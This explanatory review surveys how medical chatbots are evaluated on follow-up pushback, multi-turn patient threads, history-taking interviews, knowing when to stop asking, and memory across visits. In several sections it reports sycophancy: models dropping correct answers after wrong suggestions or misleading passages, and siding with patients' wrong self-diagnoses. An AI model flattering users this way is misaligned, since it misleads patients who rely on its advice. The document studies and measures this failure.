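In the third approach, the model answers the whole question first, and then the user objects. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025) did this with all 1,273 questions of the MedQA test set in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, and named the test MedQA-Followup. After each answer, they sent one of 14 follow-up messages. Some only ask the model to think again, for example by double-checking its reasoning. Others report that a source such as a senior clinician, several colleagues or an automatic answer checker favours a particular wrong option, and tell the model to review the question independently. A third group adds information. The most damaging messages in this group contain a passage, written by GPT-4.1, that supports the second most likely option with statements meant to be medically accurate and consistent with the correct answer.

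| Model | First answer | After requests to think again (average) | After a wrong suggestion (average) | After a misleading passage, presented as information the user found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 13.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 24.4 |

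Requests to think again made almost no difference to four of the five models, so an extra turn does not in itself reduce accuracy. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4, which Manczak and colleagues ran without its extended reasoning mode. Its accuracy fell to 69.6% after a message that asked it to remove unsupported assumptions but favoured no option. It fell much further after wrong suggestions, and part of that fall may reflect a general tendency to change its answer whenever a question is reopened.

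The misleading passages hurt every model more than an outright wrong suggestion did. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the passage steered it away from the right answer. The model did better when the user introduced the same kind of passage as "additional context to consider", keeping 29.9% of its answers correct. Patients who paste in something from a web search do much the same thing, usually without meaning to mislead.

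When Manczak and colleagues sent several challenges in a row, 85% of the combinations did less harm than the sum of the challenges' separate effects would predict.

The test never rewards a model for changing its answer, which is a weakness for evaluating patient communication. Follow-up messages that name or argue for an option always favour a wrong one, so a model could ignore everything after its first answer without lowering its score. Such a model would be dangerous for Ruth, whose later messages may contain the fact that decides the case. The two-turn version of stick-or-switch is better because it counts good switches as well as bad ones. Outside exams, other people's opinions can push a model toward right or wrong answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) reports that what clinicians tell a model can make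 its advice better or worse.

The suggestions in MedQA-Followup mostly come from professionals or documents, while *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) describes simulated consultations in which the patient holds on to a wrong self-diagnosis. Compared with ordinary consultations, accuracy dropped by 7 to 9 percentage points for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by 25.8 for the small Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B and by 39.0 for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. Random errors would match the patient's self-diagnosis a third of the time, but the actual share ranged from 46.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 81.0% for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo. All six models in the study are now old, and the larger ones were less affected.

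Researchers call this tendency to agree with the user *sycophancy*. Guo and colleagues suspect it comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training that rewards replies people rate highly, because people tend to like agreement. They did not test this. Their tables do show a large improvement between two generations of OpenAI models. On the journal cases, GPT-4o lost 16.8 points when it defended a correct answer, and GPT-5.2 lost 2.3. Newer models may well do better still, but none of these tests includes one.

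### Replaying real patient threads

All the conversations so far were built from test questions. *THREADMED-QA* (Munnangi and Savage, 2026) uses real conversations from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where people describe a health problem and volunteers answer, some of them with medical credentials that the moderators have checked. From about 1.8 million posts between 2015 and mid-2023, Munnangi and Savage extracted 2,437 threads in which the patient asked at least two follow-up questions and a verified professional answered every question. They then tested five models on 238 of these threads, containing 948 questions, which they chose so that long threads were well represented.

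In the replay, the model first answers the patient's original post. It then receives the conversation so far and the patient's next message, exactly as written years ago, and answers again, until the thread ends. GPT-4o scores each reply by comparing it with the physician's. A reply scores 1 if it matches the physician's on the explanation, next steps, warnings and urgency. It scores 0.5 if it is useful but lacks something important, such as a warning the physician gave, and 0 if it is wrong, irrelevant or dangerously misjudges the urgency. The table gives average scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

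| Model | First question | Second | Third | Fourth to sixth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 75.2 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 61.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.3 | 51.9 | 47.3 | 46.4 |
| GPT-4o | 58.2 | 51.8 | 50.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51.3 | 44.7 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 47.1 | 40.5 | 40.1 | 41.0 |

The first three columns cover the same 238 threads, so the drop in scores across them cannot come from a change in the patients. By the third question, GPT-5's score had fallen 16.2 points and Claude Haiku's 25.0. Scores then level off, although the last column includes only the longer threads and is not strictly comparable. If each error led to more errors, scores would probably keep falling after the third question.

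Over all 948 questions, GPT-5 fully matched the physician 41.2% of the time and was wrong 11.3% of the time. The judge rated most of GPT-5's other replies useful but incomplete. On 47.4% of the questions, the judge rated none of the five models' replies fully correct.

### Measuring consistency and the spread of errors

An average can hide how much the quality varies within one patient's conversation. Munnangi and Savage therefore introduced two further measures. The *conversational consistency score* (CCS) takes the difference between the best and the worst score in each conversation, averages these differences and subtracts the result from 1:

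$$CCS = 1 - \frac{d_1 + d_2 + \cdots + d_N}{N}$$

Here *N* is the number of conversations and each *d* is the difference between the best and the worst score in one of them. The *error propagation rate* (EPR) is the probability that a wrong answer comes directly after another wrong answer. With *s* as the score at turn *t*, and 0 as the score of a wrong answer, it is:

$$EPR = P(s_{t+1} = 0 \mid s_t = 0)$$

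Munnangi and Savage compare it with the probability of a wrong answer directly after a fully correct one. Five invented conversations illustrate the calculation.

| Conversation | First score | Second score | Third score | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| E | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

The differences in the last column add up to 3.5, or 0.7 on average, so the CCS is 0.3. Two wrong answers are followed by another answer, the second in C and the first in E. One of those two following answers is wrong, so the EPR is 50%. Four fully correct answers are followed by another answer (one each in A and C, two in D), and one of those four following answers is wrong, or 25%. In this example, an error is twice as likely after an error as after a correct answer.

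Conversation B shows a limitation of the consistency score, because it counts as perfectly consistent although no answer in it was fully right. In the real results, Llama 3.3 70B has the best consistency score, 63.9 out of 100, because 72.0% of its answers were partially correct. GPT-5 scores only 51.5, even though its worst answer in a conversation was on average better than Llama's worst. The score is useful for comparing models of similar quality, but a developer who maximised it alone could end up with a consistently mediocre chatbot. The share of conversations that contained both a fully correct and a completely wrong answer is more informative. It was 27.7% for Claude Haiku, 16.8% for GPT-5 and 8.0% for Llama.

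The error propagation rate, which is how often a model was wrong after a wrong answer, was between 35% and 44% for all five models. GPT-5 was wrong 38.6% of the time after a wrong answer and 6.3% of the time after a correct one, a ratio of 6.1. For Llama the figures were 40.9% and 22.0%, a ratio of 1.9. GPT-5 had the highest ratio mainly because it was seldom wrong after a correct answer, and it was no more likely than Llama to be wrong after a wrong one.

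It is also unclear whether earlier errors cause later ones, because some threads are harder than others. If a patient has a rare disease or describes it confusingly, a model is likely to get both the second and the third question wrong, even if the second answer has no influence on the third. The ratio would probably be high in either case. Separating the two explanations requires changing the earlier answers and seeing whether the later ones improve.

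### Why the scores fall

Munnangi and Savage ran that experiment by replaying the threads with the physician's replies in place of the model's own earlier ones, so that each model answered the follow-up questions after a sound conversation. This should also have removed a mismatch that arises when the model's own replies are kept. The patient wrote each follow-up in response to the physician, so it may make little sense as a response to what the model wrote.

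Performance did not recover on the third question. GPT-5 fell further, from 59.0 to 50.0, and GPT-4o and Llama each lost between 4 and 5 points. Claude Haiku gained 3.6 points, far less than the 25.0 it had lost since the first question, and Gemini's gain of 2.9 points was not statistically significant. The models' earlier mistakes can therefore explain only a small part of the decline. Munnangi and Savage conclude that follow-up questions are harder in themselves.

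That conclusion goes a little beyond the experiment. They calculate "question difficulty" by subtracting the third-question score, with the physician's replies in place, from the first-question score. The result includes every difference between a first and a third question, including how the answers are graded. According to the instructions printed in the paper, the judge sees only the latest question, the physician's answer to it and the model's answer, not the earlier conversation. For example, a model might tell a patient in its first reply to go to hospital if a fever develops, while the physician gives the same warning only in the third. If the model does not repeat the warning, the judge will find it missing and can give half marks to a conversation that contained it.

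This could also explain why three models did worse when the earlier turns contained the physician's replies. A model may not repeat warnings that the physician has already given, and the judge has no access to those earlier warnings.

The rubric also requires the model to volunteer important information whenever the physician did, even if the patient had not asked for it. In a first post, the patient usually asks a question and the physician answers it. Later messages can be as brief as "That makes sense", and the physician may reply with a precaution. The model then has to predict which precaution the physician chose. Missing it can be a shortcoming, since good clinicians raise such things unprompted, but another good clinician might have raised something else.

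Laban and Hayashi found that the earlier chat made answers worse, and this result may differ because the conversations were different. In their tasks, the first message lacks most of the facts, so an early attempt is likely to be wrong, and every later message concerns the same problem. On the forum, people usually describe their case in the first post, the models' first replies are mostly at least partly right, and a follow-up often asks something new, so the earlier chat contains less that could mislead the model. If that is the explanation, a patient who opens with "chest hurt" is at greater risk from the model's early guesses than one who writes three careful paragraphs.

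Stanwyck, Adibi and colleagues (2026) argue that tests built from exam questions overstate how strongly earlier chat biases a model's answer. Their medRxiv preprint, *Boards-style benchmarks overestimate prior-chat bias in large language models*, reports a factorial study, which varies several conditions in combination. Munnangi and Savage cite it in support of testing with realistic conversations.

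Such an overstatement could plausibly arise because stick-or-switch and MedQA-Followup make the model settle on one option at every turn, so a slight shift in its leaning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In ordinary prose, a model can acknowledge Ruth's theory about her kidneys, explain why it is unlikely and keep its main advice. A shift that a patient would notice only as a change of emphasis would count as a switch in the exam format.

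Prose is not necessarily safer, however. In the trial by Bean and colleagues, participants did little better than chance at picking the correct condition from the several a chatbot had mentioned. A reply that politely treats a wrong theory as possible may do as much harm as one that accepts it. The exam-style tests cannot detect such replies, and a judge who compares each reply with a physician's answer would catch them only if the rubric covered them.

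The forum scores also lack a human comparison, because Munnangi and Savage did not have the same judge score a second physician's answers to the follow-up questions. GPT-5's 59.0 on the third question would be a serious failing if other doctors scored 90, but if they also scored about 60, much of the decline would reflect differences between one competent doctor's advice and another's.

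## Finding out what the patient has not said

People on the medical forum usually described their case before asking anything, but many patients don't. Suppose that in year 2, after three weeks of pain, Ruth opens a new conversation and types "is back pain normal at my age?" She doesn't mention her breast cancer, perhaps because she thinks of it as over. Telling her only that back pain is very common at 54 would be accurate but could be dangerous, because breast cancer often spreads to the spine. A doctor should assess new, lasting back pain in someone who has had breast cancer, even though the cause is usually harmless.

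Information gathering is a separate skill from medical knowledge, because a model can correctly state where breast cancer spreads and still not ask Ruth whether she has had it. The model first has to recognise that a fact is missing, although nothing in her message points to cancer. It then has to ask in words she can answer. She may not understand "Any history of malignancy?", and if she considers herself cured, she may answer no to "do you have any medical conditions?" A better question is "have you ever had cancer, even if treatment went well?" Finally, the model has to stop asking when more answers would not change its advice. Once Ruth has mentioned the cancer, it hardly matters whether the pain is worse when she sits, but the model still needs to ask whether her legs are weak or numb, because a tumour may then be pressing on her spinal cord, which is an emergency.

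### What models fail to ask

In *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models* (2025), Johri, Jeong and colleagues introduced CRAFT-MD, a method that they used to turn 2,000 written cases into interviews. A language model played the patient, and the model being tested asked questions until it was ready to give a diagnosis. GPT-4 chose the right diagnosis from four options 82.0% of the time when it read the written case, but 62.7% of the time when it interviewed the patient. Without the options, its accuracy was 48.6% with the written case and 26.4% with the interview.

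Missing facts probably explain most of that loss. When Johri and colleagues condensed everything the simulated patient had revealed into one paragraph, GPT-4's accuracy on the four-option questions rose only from 62.7% to 66.9%, so the conversational format accounts for about 4 of the 19 points lost. Dermatologists who read 45 of GPT-4's interviews about skin diseases found that it had collected the full relevant history in 32, and in 24 an expert could name a single most likely diagnosis from what it had learned.

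Models several generations newer than GPT-4 still miss decisive facts. In two cases from their July 2026 study, Hua and colleagues also used a simulated patient who revealed medical facts only when the model asked. In all six runs of the leg-pain case, the model's questions revealed the long car journey that suggested a blood clot. In the vomiting case, the patient's diabetes came up in only one of six runs before the script disclosed the skipped insulin. Asking about travel is standard for a sore calf, but to ask a vomiting patient about diabetes, a model has to consider causes outside the stomach. Ruth's back pain poses the same difficulty.

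A model can also ask the right question too late in its reply. When Hua and colleagues typed the vomiting patient's first message into ChatGPT (GPT-5.5 Instant), it asked about major medical conditions only near the end of a long reply, after recommending sips of fluid and bland food. Someone who feels very ill may not read that far.

### Scoring the questions apart from the diagnosis

A wrong diagnosis after an interview can result from poor questions or from poor reasoning about good answers. *MedDDC-Eval* (Zhang, Quan and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by having each tested model conduct its own interviews, then giving all the transcripts to one other model, DeepSeek-V3, for diagnosis. Because every transcript goes to this *shared reader*, differences in its accuracy come from what the interviews uncovered.

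The test has 170 Chinese-language cases, 100 from hospital records and 70 from online consultations. For each case, medical annotators drafted questions a doctor should ask and rated their importance on three levels. Reviewers checked the questions for relevance and overlap, and only the top-rated ones became *targets*, typically eight per case. The tested model sees the opening complaint and questions a simulated patient, who answers from the facts of the case. The conversation ends when the model gives a diagnosis or uses up its *turn budget*, the maximum number of turns for that case.

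Patients also volunteer facts. If the simulated patient mentions a target before the model asks about it, the evaluator removes that target from the list for that conversation, so the model gets no credit for information it didn't have to seek. The questioning score, *T*, combines the share of the remaining targets that the model asked about with the share of its questions that matched a target:

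$$T = \frac{2M}{m + n}$$

Here *m* is the number of questions the model asked, *n* the number of targets left on the list, and *M* the number of matched pairs. Each question can match only one target and each target only one question, so a repeated question adds no match. Suppose Ruth's case has eight targets and she volunteers one, how long the pain has lasted, leaving seven. If the model asks six questions and four match, *T* is 8/13, or 62%. If it also asks how long the pain has lasted, that question matches nothing and lowers the score.

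The test has two other scores. *D* measures how well the shared reader's diagnoses match the reference diagnoses, using the same formula. *E* measures how early the useful questions came, with a deduction for turns that matched no target. The total is 0.5*D* + 0.4*T* + 0.1*E*.

The table gives results for six of the eight tested models on the hospital-record cases, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last two columns show diagnosis scores when each model read its own transcripts and when the shared reader read them.

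| Model | Questioning (*T*) | Diagnosis, model's own reading | Diagnosis, shared reader (*D*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 33.2 | 36.3 |
| Qwen3-32B with extra training | 57.2 | 40.4 | 44.6 |
| GLM-5 | 54.4 | 33.9 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3-70B-UltraMedical | 50.5 | 29.2 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 48.1 | 26.5 | 33.1 |
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 46.3 | 16.6 | 32.3 |

Baichuan-M2 was almost 13 points behind the Llama model when each diagnosed from its own interviews, but slightly ahead when the shared reader diagnosed from those same interviews. Its interviews were about as useful as the Llama model's, but it drew worse conclusions from them. Across all eight models, changing the reader reversed the order of 5 of the 28 pairs on the record cases and 10 of the 28 on the online consultations. A developer who judges how well models question patients by how well they diagnose could easily choose the wrong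 one.

Zhang and colleagues also used separate cases to train Qwen3-32B to ask better questions, rewarding it for reaching the diagnosis and covering the targets. Its total score rose by 9.6 points on the record cases and 4.6 on the online consultations. A version trained without the diagnosis reward scored higher on *E* but lower on *D* and *T*, because its questions were quicker but less useful.

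Within individual conversations, *T* and *D* were only weakly correlated, at 0.15 on the record cases and 0.10 on the online consultations. One possible reason is that a few facts often decide a case, while *T* gives every target the same credit. In Ruth's case, a model could ask about seven of the eight targets, miss the cancer and still get an excellent *T*.

The *D* scores also depend on the choice of reader. Even a perfect interview may not contain enough information for a diagnosis, which can require an examination or blood test. The main comparison includes no human doctors, so it cannot show whether 58.8 is a good score for questioning.

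### Whether the questions justify the diagnosis

*MTDiag* (Chouayfati, Fichtl and colleagues, 2026) is a dataset that addresses the possibility that a model reaches the right diagnosis by luck. It contains about 1.3 million synthetic cases, 68,000 cases from a hospital's records, and 415 from published case reports. The simulated patient chooses its replies from prewritten sentences, so it cannot invent symptoms. Software translates the symptoms in the case and in the model's questions into standard medical codes, so a program can check which symptoms the model asked about.

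Chouayfati and colleagues illustrate the idea with a patient who has had a headache for three weeks. The cause is giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can cause permanent blindness if untreated. In one dialogue, the model asks about a tender scalp, pain on chewing and changes in vision, and gets the diagnosis right. In the other, it asks about stress, screen time, hydration and family history, and settles on a tension headache. The second dialogue shows *anchoring*, which means the model's questions could only support its first guess.

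The *symptom elicitation score* weights symptoms by how often they occur in the disease, from 1.0 for those always present to 0.1 for very rare ones. A model that gives its final diagnosis before asking about enough of these symptoms commits *premature closure*, and one that names the right disease without enough evidence gets no credit for reliability. Other measures classify the harm a wrong diagnosis could do, such as delaying urgent treatment.

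These measures might not catch a failure like Ruth's. The elicitation score covers the symptoms of the disease, but an earlier cancer is part of the patient's history, so a model might get no credit for asking about it. Chouayfati and colleagues leave the systematic comparison of models to future work, so no results yet show whether the measures distinguish good interviewers from poor ones.

### Why a checklist can reward interrogation

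HealthBench's physicians wrote many criteria that require the model to ask for missing information. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turns 1,498 of these cases into a benchmark, ClinicalInquiryBench, by rewriting the criteria as questions, about five per case, each weighted by importance. The model being tested reads the conversation and writes all its follow-up questions at once. A language model then judges how many of the physicians' questions the model's questions cover. In one case, someone asks how often to vaccinate a newborn. The physicians wanted to know the country, because schedules differ, and which vaccines the baby had already received.

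Claude Sonnet covered 59% of the weighted questions when it chose how many to ask, which was about ten. It covered 64% with 20 questions, and its score kept rising up to about 40. Sun and colleagues gave the model some worked examples and a knowledge graph, a database of links between diseases, symptoms and other medical concepts. This raised its coverage with 20 questions to 77%.

The score counts only the physicians' questions that the model found. Sun and colleagues did not penalize extra questions because a question missing from the physicians' list may still be a good one. That is reasonable, but it means a model can raise its score by asking four times as many questions as the physicians did. Suppose a case has eight important questions. A model that asks 20 and covers all eight scores 100% on coverage, and one that asks six and covers four scores 50%. Both would score 57% under the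 formula for *T*. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that a patient might give up after the tenth question.

The benchmark provides no answers, so it also can't test whether a model drops questions that an earlier answer has made pointless. *Evaluation of Prompt Design and Internal Reasoning in Chatbot-Based Medical History Taking* (Thawinwisan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested full interviews, with six people acting out 66 cases. The chatbot ran on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and could take at most 15 turns. Three physicians checked each transcript against a list of the relevant facts in the case. On average, the chatbot covered 54.0% of the facts with a short instruction and no reasoning before each question, and 72.3% with a detailed instruction and reasoning. A commercial symptom checker with fixed menus covered 51.1%.

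The symptom checker, which uses fixed menus, did best on earlier illnesses, the part of the history that matters most in Ruth's case. It covered 94.7% of these items, compared with 93.0% for the best version of the chatbot and 45.6% for the most basic one. A program that always asks about past illnesses doesn't have to determine whether the question is relevant. Asking everyone routine questions may therefore be an easy safeguard, as long as the list stays short.

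Coverage was the only main outcome, and each item counted equally, so the study can't show whether the extra questions would have led to better care. The physicians' checklists also included facts that even the detailed instruction did not explicitly tell the chatbot to ask about, such as parts of the social history beyond smoking and alcohol.

### Knowing when enough is known

*When to Stop Asking* (Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues, 2026) defines the stopping point as the point at which the missing facts could no longer change the conclusion. It uses medical scores such as CHADS₂, which estimates the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. CHADS₂ gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or over, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

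An 80-year-old with heart failure already has two points, so she is at high risk whatever the other three answers are. A second patient has high blood pressure but no heart failure or diabetes, and his age and stroke history are unknown. His total could be anything from 1 to 4, so his risk category is still unknown, even though more is known about him than about her. In general, enough is known to assign a category when the lowest possible total reaches the threshold or the highest possible total is below it.

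Watanabe and colleagues gave models 120 pairs of cases with the scoring rules and asked which case in each pair had enough information. They then added one relevant fact to the other case, which still left it without enough information. Without reasoning, GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 34.2% to 52.5%, about what guessing would produce. At the model's highest reasoning setting, the rate rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%. Claude Opus 4.5's error rate rose from 12.5% to 23.3% with high reasoning effort. The models tended to mistake having more relevant facts for having enough, which Watanabe and colleagues call *factor coverage bias*. A chatbot with this bias might ask Ruth seven sensible questions about her pain and then reassure her without learning of the cancer.

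The models in this experiment didn't interview anyone, so the link to their behaviour in conversation is an inference. Most medical decisions also lack a formula for determining when the answer is settled. Still, the definition gives a clearer standard than a checklist because it allows a good interview to be short.

### When asking does harm

In month 3, when Ruth reports a temperature of 38.4 °C and says she is having chemotherapy, that is enough information for the model to send her to hospital that night. Questions about a cough or a sore throat would only delay her. A test that rewards every relevant question would favour the slower reply. A model can also raise the alarm too early. In a case of stomach pain, one of the models that Hua and colleagues tested used the language of a heart-attack emergency as soon as it had the patient's age, 60, and before it had any information on where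 the pain was or how bad it was.

Longer conversations also give a model more opportunities to say something wrong. In *TeleMedBench*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran models from 12 families, including Claude Opus 5, through simulated online consultations. Models that asked more questions and wrote longer replies tended to make better clinical decisions, but more of their consultations contained medical errors, including misleading or potentially harmful ones. The researchers caution that questioning may not cause the errors, since longer replies contain more claims. Even the best model passed all three parts of the evaluation (decisions, communication, and use of the booking and record-keeping tools) in only 23.4% of consultations.

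Song, Anik and colleagues (2026), in *Ask or Answer*, express the trade-off as a rule. Their setting is the correction of false health claims, where a chatbot can ask the user a question or reply with the correction. It should ask only if

$$R_{\text{future}} - R_{\text{now}} > c \times n$$

Here *R*<sub>now</sub> is the quality of the reply the chatbot could give now, *R*<sub>future</sub> is the expected quality of its final reply if it asks first, *n* is the number of questions it has already asked, and *c* is the penalty per question. With quality on a scale from 0 to 1 and a penalty of 0.01, the required gain rises by 0.01 with each question, so a chatbot that has asked three questions should ask a fourth only if it expects a gain of more than 0.03.

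Song and colleagues trained three small models to follow this rule with simulated users who differed in health literacy and in how firmly they believed the false claim. The rule saved turns but barely improved the replies. In one typical comparison, the trained model reached a quality of 0.72 in 3.6 turns, while a model that asked a fixed number of questions reached 0.71 in five. When the researchers removed the penalty for asking another question, conversations grew to 5.8 turns and quality fell to 0.51, below the 0.57 of a model that answered at once. Language models played the users and scored the replies, so these figures are weak evidence of how much questioning real people tolerate.

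For medical advice, the rule would need a penalty for each further question that depends on the danger of waiting. One more question does little harm when Ruth's back aches, but could do her serious harm when she has a fever during chemotherapy. The chatbot often doesn't know which situation it is in until it has asked. It can reduce this problem by putting a conditional warning and its most important question in the same short message, such as "If you are having chemotherapy, go to hospital now. Are you having any cancer treatment?"

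## Remembering a patient's history across visits

A chatbot does not have to ask about something the patient has already mentioned, as long as it still has the information. When Ruth asks in month 9 whether she may stop tamoxifen because of hot flushes, her message doesn't refer to the paroxetine she mentioned in week 1, so the chatbot has to connect the two drugs itself.

The interaction is worth raising because the US prescribing information for paroxetine says doctors should consider an antidepressant with little or no effect on the enzyme that activates tamoxifen. British product information for tamoxifen is firmer and says to avoid combining it with strong inhibitors of that enzyme whenever possible. Studies disagree on whether women who take both drugs have more recurrences, so Ruth has good reason to call her oncologist soon but no reason to panic. A good reply would also tell her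 not to stop either drug on her own, since stopping paroxetine abruptly can cause withdrawal symptoms. A chatbot that didn't know she takes tamoxifen could even make things worse, because doctors also prescribe paroxetine for hot flushes.

### Five abilities

Researchers use the word "memory" for at least five abilities, and a system can be good at one and poor at another. The table gives an example of each for Ruth.

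| Ability | What Ruth might ask | A good reply |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a fact | Which antidepressant did I tell you I take? | Paroxetine |
| Placing it in time | Was I already taking it when I had my biopsy? | Yes, she mentioned it the week the report arrived |
| Replacing it when it changes | Which antidepressant am I on now? (after a switch to venlafaxine) | Venlafaxine |
| Using it unprompted | Hot flushes keep me awake. May I stop tamoxifen? | Advice that brings up the paroxetine |
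| Abstaining when the record is silent | What dose of paroxetine do I take? | She has never mentioned the dose |

Unprompted use is the hardest of the five because most memory systems store past conversations, or short notes about them, and retrieve only the few entries that most resemble the new message. Sending the complete history with every message is expensive, and it may not fit in the model's context window. The system will easily retrieve the note on paroxetine if the patient asks about antidepressants, but a question about hot flushes is more likely to lead it to an old conversation about sleep.

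*Keep It InMind* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use a stored fact when a question calls for it only indirectly, with 125 tasks from ten areas of life. The model answered 84.0% of these questions correctly when it was given the relevant fact. When a memory system had to find the fact first, the best of six systems reached only 14.4%, although the systems could recall the same facts up to 100% of the time when asked directly. The model could use the facts and the systems had stored them, so the failure was in the search, which started from the wording of the question. Putting the fact in the model's context before the question arrived recovered most of the lost accuracy.

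### How researchers build a patient's past

Privacy rules make it hard to collect or share years of real conversations with patients, so researchers construct artificial ones, some of them from hospital records. *MedLoCoMo* (Zhang, Wang and Ding, 2026) uses MIMIC-IV, a database of real hospital records with names removed. For each admission, software gathers the discharge summary, scan reports, diagnoses, procedures and microbiology results, and a language model turns them into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. The model also summarises each conversation and uses the summary when it writes the next one, so that a chronic illness carries over between admissions.

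The resulting 100 timelines average 29.7 sessions and about 74,500 tokens (words or parts of words). A language model then wrote questions with answers of at most ten words. Some questions need evidence from one admission, others need evidence from at least two, and one in three has no answer in the record. Reviewers compared about 50 conversations and 300 questions with the evidence and found no errors.

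*MedMemoryBench* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) simulates 20 patients with chronic illnesses, based on profiles of people who use a health chatbot run by the Chinese company Ant Group. Each patient's history covers a year of illness in about 100 sessions of six to ten turns. Early in the year, the researchers planted facts that would matter later, such as an allergy, a drug the patient must avoid or a lack of money. Licensed physicians corrected the courses of illness, the dialogues and the questions. The harder version of the test adds about 200 distracting sessions per patient on general health topics or relatives' illnesses. After every ten of the patient's own sessions, the memory system being tested must answer questions from what it has stored so far.

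Other researchers invent the patients entirely. In *Synthesis and Evaluation of Long-term History-aware Medical Dialogue*, Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026) generated MediLongChat, which covers the lives of 80 people, with an average of 18 medical consultations each. They based the illnesses on a human-reviewed list of diseases and typical complications.

*ESL-Bench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes no conversations. It simulates one to five years of daily readings from wearable devices for 100 people, along with occasional medical exams and an average of 188 events per person, such as an illness or a new jogging routine. A formula defines how each event changes each reading, so a program can calculate the right answers to all 10,000 benchmark questions.

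Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Agent for Longitudinal Personal Health Management*, describe the test closest to daily use. They took the diagnoses, medicines and laboratory values of 20 MIMIC-IV patients and had a language model play each patient for 90 days. The simulated users have jobs, families and habits of speech, and some are terse or avoid discussing their health. On most days, something they write depends on information they gave 1 to 25 days earlier.

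The table shows which of the five abilities each test covers.

| Test | Recall | Time | Replacement | Unprompted use | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedLoCoMo | Yes | Yes | In part | No | Yes |
| MedMemoryBench | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only after a reminder | Only as a share of wrong answers |
| MediLongChat | Yes | Yes | In part | Only with answer options | No |
| ESL-Bench | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
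| 90-day simulation by Li, Deng and colleagues | Within one overall score | Within one overall score | Within one overall score | Within one overall score | No |

Most of the questions can be answered with a fact. MediLongChat includes "What did the patient contract on 2003-06-14?", and ESL-Bench includes a question about which month had the highest average step count. A clinician reviewing a record might want such facts, but a patient is more likely to ask what to do. In MedMemoryBench, 381 of the 1,939 questions call for open-ended advice.

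The generated conversations are also tidier than real ones. A model that writes dialogue from a discharge summary has the patient report everything in it, in the right order and with the correct drug names. Ruth might write "my usual tablets" one month and "the happy pills" the next. MedLoCoMo also over-represents people with many hospital admissions, whose histories are largely emergencies and operations, whereas much of what a chatbot needs to remember comes up between visits. A low score on such clean material is therefore stronger evidence that a model can't remember a patient's history than a high score is that it can. Li, Liu and colleagues make the same point about their own benchmark, which they call a "necessary-condition test".

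### Recalling, dating and updating

Models find a fact within one session much more reliably than they combine facts from several sessions. The table shows some of the MedLoCoMo results, in percent.

| Model | Correct, evidence from one admission | Correct, evidence from several | Declines unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 88.4 | 39.9 | 90.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.8 | 31.3 | 92.3 |
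| Gemma3-27B | 44.0 | 23.8 | 53.0 |
| MedGemma-27B | 37.2 | 12.9 | 64.6 |
| Lingshu-32B | 27.5 | 22.0 | 0.0 |

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 88.4% to 39.9% even though it can read 400,000 tokens at once, more than twice the length of the longest timeline. It could read each timeline in full but had trouble combining the evidence. MedGemma, a version of Gemma with medical training, gave fewer correct answers than the general model.

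Hu and colleagues report a similar decline. For four of their five models, answers about several consultations overlapped less with the reference answers than answers about a single consultation did. For DeepSeek-R1, the overlap fell from 33.5 to 20.4 out of 100. These low scores are weak evidence of the models' absolute ability, because the measure counts shared words and a correct answer in a full sentence scores poorly.

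Recent results on dating and updating come from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MedGraph*, published in November. Their memory system works in three steps:

1. After each session, a language model extracts the clinical facts and labels each with a date and the person it concerns.
2. Successive facts about the same drug, diagnosis or measurement form a chain, so the system can mark the current one and keep the earlier ones.
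3. When a question arrives, the system searches only the patient's own facts. It also adds a profile listing her current medicines and every allergy, contraindication and drug interaction on record, whatever the question is about.

The researchers tested MedGraph against five existing systems on ten of the MedMemoryBench patients, with the distracting sessions included. GPT-5.1 wrote the answers for all six systems. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for MedGraph and the strongest rival overall, which searches the raw conversations for passages similar in meaning to the question.

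| Type of question | Similarity search | MedGraph |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fact | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| When something happened, or what happened on a date | 46.3 | 68.4 |
| Current state, or how it has changed | 42.0 | 61.0 |
| Multiple choice that depends on the patient's history | 69.8 | 72.4 |
| Advice that depends on the patient's history | 22.2 | 37.9 |
| Chain of reasoning across three to five facts | 17.2 | 15.1 |
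| Average | 41.4 | 51.9 |

Recording the date of each fact helps most with questions about time and current state. Mem0, which overwrites old notes when new information arrives, did slightly better than MedGraph on questions about current state (63.0%) but scored only 36.2% on questions about time. If Ruth's chatbot replaced "paroxetine" with "venlafaxine", its notes would show what she takes now but not that she took paroxetine with tamoxifen for a month, which her oncologist may want to know.

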